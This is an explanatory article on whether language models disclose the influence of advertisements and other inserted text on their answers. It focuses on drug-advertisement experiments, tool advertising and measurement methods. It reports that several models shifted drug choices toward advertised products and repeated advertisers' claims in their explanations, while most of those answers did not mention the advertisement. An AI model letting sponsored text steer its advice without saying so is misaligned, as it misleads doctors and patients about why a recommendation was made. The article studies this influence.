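# Whether language models disclose outside influences on their written answers

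## How outside text reaches a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and a growing amount of software for doctors. Besides the user's messages, a model often receives instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, passages from websites, results from other software, and sometimes advertisements. This outside text can change what the model recommends and the reasons it gives, and the user may never see it.

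Suppose a doctor is choosing a first drug for a patient with uncomplicated high blood pressure. She gives a model the patient's details and asks it to choose among amlodipine, lisinopril, telmisartan and chlorthalidone. The text sent to the model also includes, above her question, a short passage labeled "Advertisement" that praises telmisartan for its convenient once-daily dose. The model picks telmisartan and gives the once-daily dose as a reason.

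The answer contains no medical errors, and telmisartan is a standard first choice. But so are the other three drugs, and patients normally take those once a day too, so the stated reason doesn't really explain why the model chose telmisartan. From the answer alone, the doctor can't tell whether the model would have recommended the same drug without the advertisement. The doctor is fictional, but Omar and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on similar drug advertising, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in November 2026.

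### What the model works from

A model's *context* is everything it receives before it answers. This includes instructions from the *operator* (the company that runs the product and decides what goes into the context), the user's messages, any web pages or tool results the software has fetched, and anything else someone has inserted. *Inserted content* is text from a third party that the user did not need in order to state the question. The telmisartan advertisement is inserted content, whereas the patient's age is part of the question.

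The product's software joins all of this into one long sequence, with markers to show where the operator's instructions end and the user's message starts. The model then calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the entire sequence so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. So the advertisement, like the patient's blood pressure, is an input to every step of the calculation. Training teaches models to treat the parts differently, for instance to follow the operator's instructions over those on a web page, and a model may well have learned to discount text labeled "Advertisement". But these learned habits can fail, and the calculation has no built-in separation between the advertisement and the rest of the text.

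Nor does the calculation leave behind a list of the passages that mattered. Researchers can study the numbers inside a model, but those numbers don't arrive sorted into "this came from the patient's history" and "this came from the advertiser". Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, argue that any system with sponsored content should have to keep such a record, which they call provenance. They write $x$ for the user's prompt, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the pieces of information that the system draws on, some of them sponsored, and $y$ for the output. Provenance is then a mapping

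$$\phi: y_i \to (0,1)^{\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}}$$

which gives each output token $y_i$ a score between 0 and 1 for each source, according to what that source contributed. That they list this as a requirement is a fair sign that models don't supply it by themselves.

A score for each token would help the doctor trace the phrase "once-daily" to the advertisement. It would help less in explaining why the model chose "telmisartan" over the other three names, which is her main worry. She already knows where that word came from, because it is in her own question.

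### Who writes the text and who can see it

Operator instructions usually come first in the context. The operator writes them, and the user normally can't read them. The instructions may set the product's tone or list forbidden topics, and an operator with a sponsor can add a line that favours the sponsor's product.

Text that the user pastes in is, at least in principle, the outside text most visible to her, since all of it has been on her screen. But she may not have read all of it, such as a sponsor's paragraph at the bottom of an article.

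When a product searches the web, its software copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's context. The owners of those pages wrote the passages, possibly with AI products in mind. The user typically gets a link to the page but doesn't see which passage the model received, and a page can contain text that a browser never displays.

The outside text in patient records need not be commercial. Hospital software might give a model years of referral letters, discharge summaries and other clinicians' notes, all of which the doctor is allowed to read but often has no time to. If someone recorded a drug allergy by mistake in 2019 and others copied the entry into later notes, the model receives an entry that looks just like a correct one.

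Tools are probably the hardest route for a user to inspect. A tool is a program that the model can call while it works, such as a shop search or a drug database, and its result goes straight into the context. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting tools to AI products. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues looked for advertising in these tools in November 2026 (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Of the 101,363 open MCP servers they could reach, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned advertisements in response to test queries. Such advertising is rare so far, although the count excludes servers that require a login.

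The researchers checked the 6,499 advertisements they collected for five signs of disclosure: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the advertisement, a statement of the commercial relationship, and some separation from ordinary results. Only 9.3% had the label, and 42.2% had none of the five. Many were affiliate links, which are fairly harmless because they earn the tool's owner a commission on a result that might have appeared anyway. Sponsored items were much less common but more worrying, because they can change which results the model receives and in what order.

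Advertising rules in the United States and the European Union rely on a person seeing the advertisement next to its label. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that a label in a tool result is just more text in the model's context, and it reaches the user only if the model passes it on. They propose giving the label its own field in MCP, so that the product can display it whatever the model writes.

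### Explanations and reasoning traces

The doctor's answer came with reasons. An *explanation* here means the reasons a model writes for the reader in its answer. Some models also produce a *reasoning trace*, which is working text they write before the answer. In the trace, a model might go through the four drugs one at a time and reconsider its first choice. Companies often hide the trace or show only a summary of it.

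A model writes its reasoning trace and its explanation in the same way, one token after another, but the answer continues from the trace. An advertisement in the model's input can therefore affect the answer directly or through the trace. In the trace, the model might mention the advertisement and dismiss it, or mention it and rely on it, and the explanation might omit it either way. A doctor who reads only the explanation could not tell which had happened.

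The trace can also omit an outside influence because of how the system is built. Wu and Bao propose a design for AI systems with advertising in which the software fetches ordinary information and sponsored text at the same time, but adds the sponsored text to the context only after the model has reasoned over the ordinary information alone. The trace could then contain no mention of the sponsor even if the answer favoured the sponsor's product.

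### Where advertising stands in late 2026

ChatGPT has the best-documented advertising of any AI assistant. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements are shown to users of the Free plan and of Go, a low-cost subscription, but not to users of the more expensive personal plans or of business and education accounts. They appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI is testing another format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape or rank what ChatGPT writes. By default, the model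 can't see an advertisement, but the user can share it with the model by opening the advertisement's menu and selecting "Ask ChatGPT".

The content of the conversation helps determine which advertisement the user sees. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reported in September that an optional feature also adapts an advertiser's headline to the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced this feature along with a test of Sponsored Agents. In the test, a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. OpenAI told the press that these agents are clearly labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own responses and from the original chat.

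Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertisements in a deployed chatbot. It confirmed that ChatGPT shows ads below the response, separate from the generated text. For the stronger claim that ads don't influence the answers, the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's word.

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compiled the other large companies' official documentation as of May 2026. Their compilation covers Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries in its search results), the AI search engine Perplexity, and the chatbots of Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

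| Product | Paid advertising | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in a session triggers the advertisement, and an "ad voice" explains how the two connect |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Google's existing auctions and ranking signals select the advertisements |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats that Meta discloses | Conversations with the AI may be a basis for advertisements elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
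| Perplexity | Product cards, not sponsored | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | No sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placements |

Qiu and Mei knew of no production system whose documentation disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. Google comes closest in where it places ads, while Microsoft's "ad voice" uses words to connect the ad to the conversation.

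OpenAI loosened its rules on health advertising in ChatGPT during 2026. In the first test, it did not allow advertisements near the topics of health, mental health or politics (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*), and it took no healthcare advertisers, according to AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT*. By August, some health advertisements could run and the rules had changed four times since March, according to Southern (2026), *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

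OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, version of 20 November) let the company approve health advertisers case by case in the United States and generally exclude them elsewhere. The eligible categories include hospitals, health insurance, dental services, dietary supplements, medical tests and disease awareness campaigns, but not prescription drugs. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which govern merchants' product listings, also prohibit prescription-only medicines.

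OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of chats about a sensitive health condition of the user, a family member or a close friend. The company told AdExchanger that this holds even if the user has only "strongly implied" the condition. The restriction has narrowed from health to personal health, so advertisements can still appear with general health questions. WebMD Ignite, an agency that places advertisements for hospitals, is targeting people who want to understand heart health.

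The doctor's question is hard to classify under these rules. Her patient is neither family nor a friend. Another entry in the policy covers any real person in a vulnerable state, such as someone with a serious health condition, but uncomplicated high blood pressure may not qualify.

### Beside the answer or inside the context

As OpenAI describes its system, the telmisartan advertisement could not affect the model's answer to the doctor through ChatGPT's advertising. Prescription drugs are not in any category eligible for advertising. Even if they were, the model would write its answer without reading the advertisement, which would appear below the answer. The advertisement might still sway the doctor, but she could see it and discount it.

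Wu and Bao call this a static advertisement, meaning one that is separate from the platform's own content and doesn't change it. They call an answer a generative advertisement when the model wrote it from information that included sponsored content. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) had ChatGPT produce both kinds for a fictional user with symptoms of depression. One answer gives ordinary advice and ends with a line advertising a mattress brand. Another suggests Lexapro, an antidepressant, as part of the advice. Erickson says Lexapro might help this person, but the problem is that a paid suggestion would look just like a medical one. He wrote prompts to get these answers, so they aren't evidence that any product behaves this way, but they do show how easily someone who controls part of the model's context can produce them.

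When a study puts an advertisement in a model's context and finds an effect, the finding is relevant wherever sponsored text does enter the context, whether through tool results, web pages, an operator's instructions, or a product for clinicians whose operator decides to build it that way. It does not show that ChatGPT's advertising has that effect.

Where such text does get in, the first thing to ask is whether it changed the answer. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities,

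$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

where $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ the user's preferences, $c$ the situation and $\pi$ the intervention, here the advertisement. In practice a researcher would put the doctor's question to the model many times with the advertisement and many times without it, and compare how often telmisartan wins. It might win equally often, and the advertisement could still have changed the wording, for example by putting the once-daily dose into the explanation. That needs a check of its own. The remaining question is whether the model said so, either that an advertisement was there or that it made a difference to the recommendation.

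## When an advertisement has changed an answer

In a *paired comparison*, the model answers the doctor's question with and without the telmisartan advertisement, while everything else stays the same. *Influence* means a difference in the answers that the inserted content causes. When the model has to choose from a list, the easiest difference to measure is the *shift*, the change in how often it chooses the advertised option, in percentage points. If the model chooses telmisartan 35% of the time without the advertisement and 48% of the time with it, the shift is 13 points.

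A shift of zero doesn't rule out influence. The advertisement might leave telmisartan at 35% but move 20% of the answers from amlodipine to chlorthalidone, perhaps because it contains criticism of amlodipine. The paired comparison shows only that the advertisement made a difference, not whether the influenced answers are worse than the ones they replaced, just as good, or better.

### Why one repeat is not enough

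When a model writes an answer, the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model picks telmisartan 35% of the time whether or not it has read an advertisement. The doctor asks once without the advertisement and once with it. She has a 23% chance (0.65 × 0.35) of getting one of the other three drugs the first time and telmisartan the second, and she would then naturally blame the advertisement even though it had no effect.

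Adding runs reduces the margin of error only slowly. With 20 runs with the advertisement and 20 without it, each measured rate still has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points in either direction. She would need about 240 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested whether OpenAI's models answer health questions differently through ChatGPT than through the API (application programming interface), the direct connection that software developers and most researchers use. They took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and submitted each one to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times through each route, in a new session each time. Two answers from the same route would also differ, so they measured the variation within each route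 as well as the difference between the two.

The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited show why this was necessary. For each pair of answers, the researchers divided the number of pages that both cited by the number that either cited. This overlap was 17 to 18% for two answers to the same question by the same route, and 10.9% between ChatGPT and the API. Changing the route therefore lowered the overlap by about 7 points, but most of the disagreement occurred even when the route was the same.

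The medical content varied less than the citations. Two GPT-5.3 answers produced by the same route shared about 65% of the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that they added to the patient's question, compared with about 62% for answers produced by different routes. The unstable citations still matter for advertising, because if a cited page contains sponsored text, that text will be in the model's context on some runs and not on others, even when the user types the same question.

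In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) evaluated 1,536 answers that ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave to shopping questions. They concluded that audits of commercial advice have to account for repeated responses.

A researcher also has to keep the user's wording the same with and without the advertisement. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the treatments that 41 models recommend in 19 mental health cases, varying who seemed to be asking and what kind of recommendation the person wanted. With no advertising involved, many models answered a clinician as a colleague would and gave lay people simpler, more hedged recommendations. If the question with the advertisement also sounded more like a clinician's, a researcher could blame the advertisement for a change that the wording caused.

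### How Omar and colleagues tested drug advertisements

Omar and colleagues ran their experiments in February 2026 and published the results as *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*. They tested 12 models (three from Google, five from OpenAI and four from Anthropic) and collected 258,559 usable responses to 33 clinical scenarios. They reported no outside funding or conflicts of interest, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

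The main experiment used 13 scenarios about prescription drugs. In each, a model read a case written by a physician and had to recommend one of four named drugs, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). In some runs, a labeled advertisement for one of the drugs, a real product, appeared before the case, while the patient's details and the four options stayed the same. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it, so the models were not simply obeying an instruction.

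Accounts differ slightly on where the advertisement appeared. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) places it immediately before the case but also describes a chatbot that saw the ad first, which could suggest that the ad came in an earlier message. Portfolio specifies that the advertisement came at the start of the user's message and that every test was a single question and answer in a new conversation. The model therefore received the advertisement and the case together.

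The fictional doctor's advertisement appears in the same position. Sponsored text would also end up there if a user pasted an article containing it above her question, or if an app added it to her message before sending it. Models may treat web pages and tool results differently, so an advertisement in one of those could shift answers by a larger or smaller amount. Omar and colleagues did not measure that shift.

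These studies also did not test complete chatbot products or separate banners, such as the ads OpenAI places below ChatGPT's answers. Pu and colleagues found that the medical content of an answer changed much less between ChatGPT and the API than its length and formatting did, which is mildly reassuring about complete products. But their questions contained no advertisements, and a product's hidden instructions could well cover how the model should treat one.

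### How far the choices moved

The models chose the drug in question 35.0% of the time without an advertisement for it and 47.6% of the time with one. Omar and colleagues report an increase of 12.7 points, with a 95% interval from 9.1 to 16.2. Picking at random among four drugs would give 25%, so the advertised drugs were already fairly popular without the advertisement.

Portfolio reproduces the results for each model:

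| Model | Company | Chosen without the ad (%) | Chosen with the ad (%) | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 36.6 | 71.9 | +35.3 (23.7 to 46.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 32.4 | 64.5 | +32.1 (21.8 to 41.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 38.6 | 60.7 | +22.2 (11.8 to 33.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | 29.5 | 47.6 | +18.1 (6.5 to 31.1) |
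| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 34.6 | 51.1 | +16.6 (6.8 to 27.5) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 36.2 | 45.5 | +9.3 (0.9 to 19.1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 36.2 | 43.8 | +7.6 (0.2 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 34.2 | 37.2 | +3.1 (−2.0 to 8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 34.8 | 43.3 | +8.5 (1.2 to 17.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 31.9 | 35.7 | +3.8 (−7.5 to 13.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 36.2 | 35.6 | −0.6 (−14.1 to 12.9) |
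| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 38.4 | 34.5 | −3.6 (−17.0 to 8.6) |
| All 12 models | | 35.0 | 47.6 | +12.7 (9.1 to 16.2) |

The overall shift of 12.7 is the plain average of the 12 shifts in the table, so every model has equal weight. (Subtracting the two overall rates gives 12.6 because of rounding.) The average is a fair summary of these 12 models, but it doesn't indicate what a typical user would encounter, since people don't use the 12 equally.

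For eight of the models, the whole interval lies above zero, although only just for GPT-5 Mini. Of the other four, GPT-5.2 has a fairly narrow interval, which is good evidence that the advertisements moved its choices by no more than about 8 points on average. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker, even though its estimated shift is closer to zero. Its interval runs from −14.1 to 12.9, so even a shift as large as the average for all 12 models would fit the data. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, the data fit anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of almost 9.

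The intervals are probably this wide because the main experiment had only 13 scenarios, not because there were too few responses. An average over 13 scenarios is imprecise if an advertisement raises the drug's share by 40 points in one and lowers it by 30 in another. The experiments together collected a quarter of a million responses, about 21,500 per model, and even a fraction of that would make the chance variation between runs small.

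If that explanation is right, an interval as wide as Claude Sonnet 4.5's means that the shifts in individual scenarios typically differ from the model's average by about 20 points. The advertisements would then be changing many of the model's answers, in both directions, even though it looks unaffected on average. Making the average much more certain would require more scenarios, not more runs of the same 13 questions.

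The published figures differ widely between companies, averaging 29.9 points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and 2.0 for Anthropic's. These averages are practically the same as the preprint's figures reported in Inc. Russia. Omar and colleagues treat the comparisons as descriptive and did not identify what in the models' development or training caused the differences. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of the kind of model, because all three Gemini models belong to Google's Flash line, which Google builds for speed and low cost, while Anthropic's four include Opus, its larger and more expensive line.

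All three companies have also released newer models since February. Pu and colleagues record that ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.3 Instant by April and that OpenAI released the GPT-5.5 family on 23 April. They also found that several differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed direction between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The shifts in the table could therefore be smaller or larger in later models, and only a new paired comparison would show which.

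### Four complete reversals

In four model-scenario pairings, including one heart failure case, the model always chose the drug when shown the advertisement and never chose it otherwise. Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026) describes these as four scenarios, which makes it sound as if every model reversed its answer in them. If every model faced all 13 scenarios, there were 156 pairings, so complete reversals were rare. If each pairing counted equally, these four alone would account for about 2.6 points of the 12.7-point average change.

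The reversals also show that a model can give the same answer on every run and still be easy to sway. One paragraph of advertising made these models switch from never choosing the drug to choosing it every time. A doctor who asked one of them the same question 50 times without the advertisement might reasonably conclude that the model had a firm medical reason to avoid the drug.

### How many choices the advertisements caused

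The two overall rates set a minimum for how many of the advertised-drug choices came from the advertisements. Take 1,000 answers that the models gave after reading an advertisement. They chose the advertised drug in 476 of them. Without the advertisement, they would have chosen it in about 350. So in at least 126 of the 476 cases, the model would otherwise have chosen something else:

$$\frac{47.6 - 35.0}{47.6} \approx 0.26$$

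This is a minimum because an advertisement can also make a model avoid the drug. Suppose the advertisement stopped the model from choosing the drug in 50 of the 1,000 cases. It must then have caused 176 other choices of the drug to bring the total to 476. The 26% is also uncertain because the shift of 12.6 is an estimate. Replacing 12.6 with the ends of its 95% interval gives a range between a fifth and a third.

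The minimum share of a model's choices of the advertised drug that depended on the advertisement varies widely. It is 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 8% for GPT-5.2, but the interval for GPT-5.2 includes zero, so its true minimum may be zero.

Nobody could go through the 476 answers and pick out the 126. Epidemiologists can likewise estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking, but not which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy. A doctor whose model recommends telmisartan after an advertisement has even less to go on, since she may not know that there was an advertisement. The four complete reversals are a partial exception. In those cases the model never chose the drug without the advertisement, so practically every choice of it came from the advertisement. Even then, the effect is visible only when answers given with and without the advertisement are compared.

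### Acceptable drugs and unsuitable ones

The share of answers that agreed with clinical guidelines stayed high throughout, and in the main experiment it rose by 3.6 points with the advertisement. It probably rose because the guidelines recommend most of the advertised drugs, so the shift toward those drugs replaced some answers that the guidelines would not support. A test that scored only medical correctness would have rated the models slightly higher with advertising than without it.

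Portfolio points out that two medically acceptable drugs can differ in how well they work, their side effects and their price. Switching from amlodipine to telmisartan might make no difference to the doctor's patient, or it might raise the patient's monthly bill. Omar and colleagues did not measure costs, prescriptions or patients' health.

They also tested whether advertisements could push the models toward bad choices, by advertising dietary supplements that lacked scientific support and drugs that were less suitable for the patient or that the patient had a medical reason not to take. With the advertisement, recommendations of the supplements fell by 0.6 points and choices of the inferior drugs rose by 0.7 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a small effect.

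ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* concludes that the models generally resisted this kind of promotion. That may be right, which would mean that a model uses an advertisement to choose between drugs only when the medical evidence does not settle the choice.

A small shift in percentage points is weak evidence of resistance when a model rarely chooses the drug anyway. In the main experiment, the odds of choosing the advertised drug rose from 35:65 to 47.6:52.4, a factor of about 1.7. Suppose a model would choose a clearly inferior drug 1% of the time without an advertisement. If an advertisement also multiplied those odds by 1.7, the rate would rise to 1.7%, a shift of only 0.7 points. The 1% is hypothetical, and the four reversals show that the effect varied considerably across cases. Still, an advertisement for a bad drug could multiply the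 odds as much as one for a good drug and barely change the percentages. A real shift of 0.7 points toward a contraindicated drug might worry the doctor, because it would affect seven in every 1,000 patients.

### What the missing control would show

Omar and colleagues compared an advertisement with no advertisement. They did not test the same product text without its advertising label. Write $p_0$ for how often a model chooses the drug with nothing inserted, $p_t$ for how often it does so with the product text alone, and $p_a$ for how often it does so with the text and the label. Then

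$$p_a - p_0 = (p_t - p_0) + (p_a - p_t)$$

where $p_t - p_0$ is the effect of the text and $p_a - p_t$ is the effect of the label. The experiment measured only the sum, 12.7 points. The text alone might have produced a shift of 20 points, of which the label took back about seven. Or the label might have made no difference at all. Which of these is right affects how to read several awkward cases.

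An advertisement that changes an answer counts as an influence even if it is true and relevant. Suppose the telmisartan advertisement cites a real trial in patients much like the doctor's, and the model chooses telmisartan because of it. The recommendation might be better as a result, just as a colleague's might be after reading about the trial in a sales leaflet. But it also depended on which company's text the model was shown, and the makers of the other three drugs may have trials that are just as good.

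If the label reduced the shift, the model would be giving true information less weight because of its source. That seems sensible up to a point, because a seller chooses which true facts to print. If the shift were the same without the label, the label would evidently not be making the model any more careful about that choice.

Even if an advertisement's text had a large effect on answers, that would not show that models respond to good evidence. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments on product recommendations in which a less established brand competed with one the models normally favoured. The weaker brand reliably won head-to-head comparisons when its description included authoritative language, such as made-up claims of clinical evidence. This language helped a product about as much as adding 0.17 points to its rating. A model that chooses telmisartan because of a real trial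 might also have chosen it if the trial had been invented.

**The advertisement only makes the name more prominent.** The doctor's question contains the word "telmisartan" once. An advertisement just before the case might repeat it several times, and the repetition alone could make the model more likely to write it. This influence has no medical basis, so it is harder to defend than influence through a real trial.

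The unlabeled text would help show whether the result is specific to advertising. If it had the same effect, an old discharge letter that mentions telmisartan three times might sway the model as much as a paid advertisement, and no rule about labeling advertisements would help. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of information, researchers would also need a version that repeats the name just as often but makes no claims about the drug.

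**The advertisement makes the model avoid the drug.** A model might have learned to distrust anything labeled as advertising and so choose the drug less often. The −3.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 are not evidence of this, because the interval is far too wide. But a real negative shift would be as much an influence as a positive one. A patient for whom telmisartan was the best choice would get something else because telmisartan had been advertised. A competitor could exploit this by inserting a crude advertisement for telmisartan.

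The missing control would help to find the cause. If the model chose telmisartan more often with the product text alone but less often with the labeled version, the label would be responsible for the drop. If it chose telmisartan less often with both versions, the more likely cause would be something in the text, such as a list of side effects. The model might then have avoided telmisartan for a reason the doctor would accept.

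## How advertising claims enter the written explanation

The once-daily dose in the fictional doctor's answer may have come from the advertisement, but the model could also have learned it from any pharmacology textbook. To find out whether advertisements supply the reasons in an explanation, a researcher has to compare how often their claims appear in explanations with how often they would appear without the advertisements.

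### Counting claims in free text

*Claim uptake* is the share of an advertisement's claims that reappear in the model's explanation. Suppose the telmisartan advertisement makes five claims: the drug lowers blood pressure, patients take it once a day, each dose works for a full 24 hours, it causes less coughing than lisinopril, and doctors in 60 countries prescribe it. An explanation that mentions the once-daily dose and the coughing has a claim uptake of two out of five, or 40%. For an advertisement with $m$ claims,

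$$U = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if claim $j$ appears in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. A study then averages $U$ over many answers.

Splitting the advertisement into claims takes some judgement. If the researcher treats the once-daily dose and the 24-hour effect as a single claim, the same explanation scores two out of four, or 50%. An uptake figure therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing two groups of answers scored against the same list of claims.

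Someone then has to check every answer against every claim. "One tablet each morning" probably counts as the once-daily claim. "Amlodipine is also a once-daily drug" applies the advertiser's point to a different product. A model might also write that once-daily dosing is no reason to prefer telmisartan, since all four drugs have it. That would be the most sensible use of the claim, but a careless coder would count it as uptake. The researchers need written rules for these cases before they start counting. The coders also shouldn't know which answers followed an advertisement, because people who expect to find its claims tend to find more of them.

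Normally two people code at least a sample of the same answers, to see whether they agree. Raw agreement can be flattering. If each coder marks a claim as present in 10% of the checks, they will agree 82% of the time by pure chance ($0.1^2 + 0.9^2$). A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agree on 90% of these checks have a kappa of only 0.44, which is mediocre.

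When a study has thousands of long answers, researchers often use another language model to code them. *Curbside Chatbots* used a judging model to record, among other things, whether each of its 35,055 answers about mental health treatment advised the reader to consult a professional. Such a judge is cheap, but it can make the same mistake thousands of times, so people should compare a sample of its decisions with their own. In an advertising study, it would also be wise to give the judge a neutral list of claims instead of the advertisement, which might sway the judge too.

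That audit shows how misleading a raw count could be. No advertisement accompanied the questions, yet 85.4% of the answers advised seeing a professional, including about 95% of those to patients and caregivers and 65.9% of those to clinicians. American drug advertisements typically tell people to ask their doctor. A coder who listed that as a claim would find it in most answers, whether or not the model had read the advertisement. The word "approved" also came straight after "FDA" (the US drug regulator) 7,385 times, or about once for every five answers. Finding an advertiser's claim of FDA approval in an answer would therefore be poor evidence that the model took it from the advertisement.

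### The free-text experiment

Omar and colleagues mostly studied which drug a model chose, but in one exploratory experiment they also had the models explain the choice. According to Portfolio, they used three models that had reacted differently in the main experiment: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. They analyzed 2,340 responses, 1,560 given after an advertisement and 780 without one.

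The totals would fit a design with 13 scenarios, in which each model answered each scenario 20 times without an advertisement and 20 times with each of two advertisements ($3 \times 13 \times 60 = 2{,}340$). Other designs would give the same totals, and press coverage of the study doesn't describe the exact arms, how the researchers coded the text, or how claim uptake differed between the three models.

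The experiment was exploratory, meaning the researchers used it to look for patterns, not to independently confirm the main result. They picked three models that had reacted differently, so the average over them isn't an estimate for models in general.

When three models were asked to give reasons, the advertisements raised the share of answers recommending the advertised drug by an average of 14.2 percentage points, compared with 15.0 points for the same models in the main experiment. Asking for reasons therefore seems to have done little to protect the models from the advertisements. The advertisement for telmisartan also made the drug easier to justify, which may be why asking for reasons did not expose the lack of a good reason to prefer it.

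When the models recommended the advertised drug, their explanations included 52.7% of the advertisement's claims on average, compared with 19.4% in what HealthDay (2026) calls "other responses". Yet only 29.9% of the responses that followed an advertisement mentioned it. Shryock (2026) writes in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models repeated the claims more often than they mentioned the advertisement. That may be true, but these percentages can't show it, because 52.7% is an average share of claims per answer and 29.9% is a share of answers. The figure comparable to 29.9% would be the share of answers that repeated at least one claim.

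The models also rated their own confidence on a three-point scale, and the ratings stayed close to the maximum. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the advertisement did not change them. Because the ratings started near the top, the experiment couldn't have detected much of an increase. They could have fallen, though, and a fall would have been useful, because confidence should be low when an advertisement decides a close call between four reasonable drugs. The doctor would have seen fluent medical reasons and a high confidence rating, neither of which would have shown her that the advertisement had tipped the choice.

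### Which answers to compare

The gap between 52.7% and 19.4% is weaker evidence than it looks that the advertisements supplied the reasons, because anyone who recommends a drug will name its merits, and its advertisement lists the same merits. A pharmacist who had never seen the telmisartan advertisement would still mention more of the advertisement's claims when recommending telmisartan than when recommending amlodipine.

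Measuring the advertisement's effect requires a comparison with explanations the model wrote for the same drug without having read the advertisement. No press account of the experiment gives that figure. Suppose, hypothetically, that explanations for telmisartan contain 53% of the advertisement's claims after the model reads it, and explanations for the other drugs contain 19%. Without the missing figure, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to the advertisement.

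The published pair of numbers doesn't show whether the advertisement changed what the model writes about telmisartan or only made the model recommend it more often. If telmisartan explanations written without the advertisement contain 50% of its claims, the advertisement barely changed the explanations, and the model gave its usual reasons for the drug. If they contain only 20%, the advertisement added another third of its claims to the explanations, and the model would be writing its medical reasons partly from the seller's copy.

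Whether the published figures can narrow this down depends on what the "other responses" were. They might be answers in which the model read the advertisement and chose a different drug. In that case, the 19.4% figure is no evidence of how the model explains the advertised drug by itself.

They might instead be the answers written without an advertisement. These would include some recommendations of the same drug, and a little arithmetic gives a sense of the possible baseline. Suppose the models chose the drug 35% of the time without an advertisement, as in the main experiment, and that the 65% of answers recommending other drugs contained 10% of the claims. For the overall average to be 19.4%, explanations for the same drug must have contained

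$$\frac{19.4 - 0.65 \times 10}{0.35} \approx 37\%$$

of the claims. The advertisement would then have added about 16 points, roughly half of what the published gap suggests. If the answers recommending other drugs contained none of the claims, the baseline would be about 55%, and the advertisement would have added nothing. That last assumption is extreme, but the published averages don't exclude it.

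Even the right average can hide what happened. Here is an invented breakdown for the doctor's telmisartan advertisement:

| Claim | In telmisartan explanations after the ad | In telmisartan explanations without the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood pressure | 100% | 100% |
| One dose a day | 60% | 15% |
| Works for a full 24 hours | 50% | 45% |
| Less coughing than lisinopril | 50% | 50% |
| Doctors in 60 countries prescribe it | 5% | 0% |
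| Average | 53% | 42% |

The average rises by only 11 points, but the once-daily claim becomes four times as common. This claim is the weakest medical reason on the list, since the other three drugs are also taken once daily. A doctor who knew this would discount it but could still take the point about coughing seriously, because that point appears just as often without the advertiser's influence.

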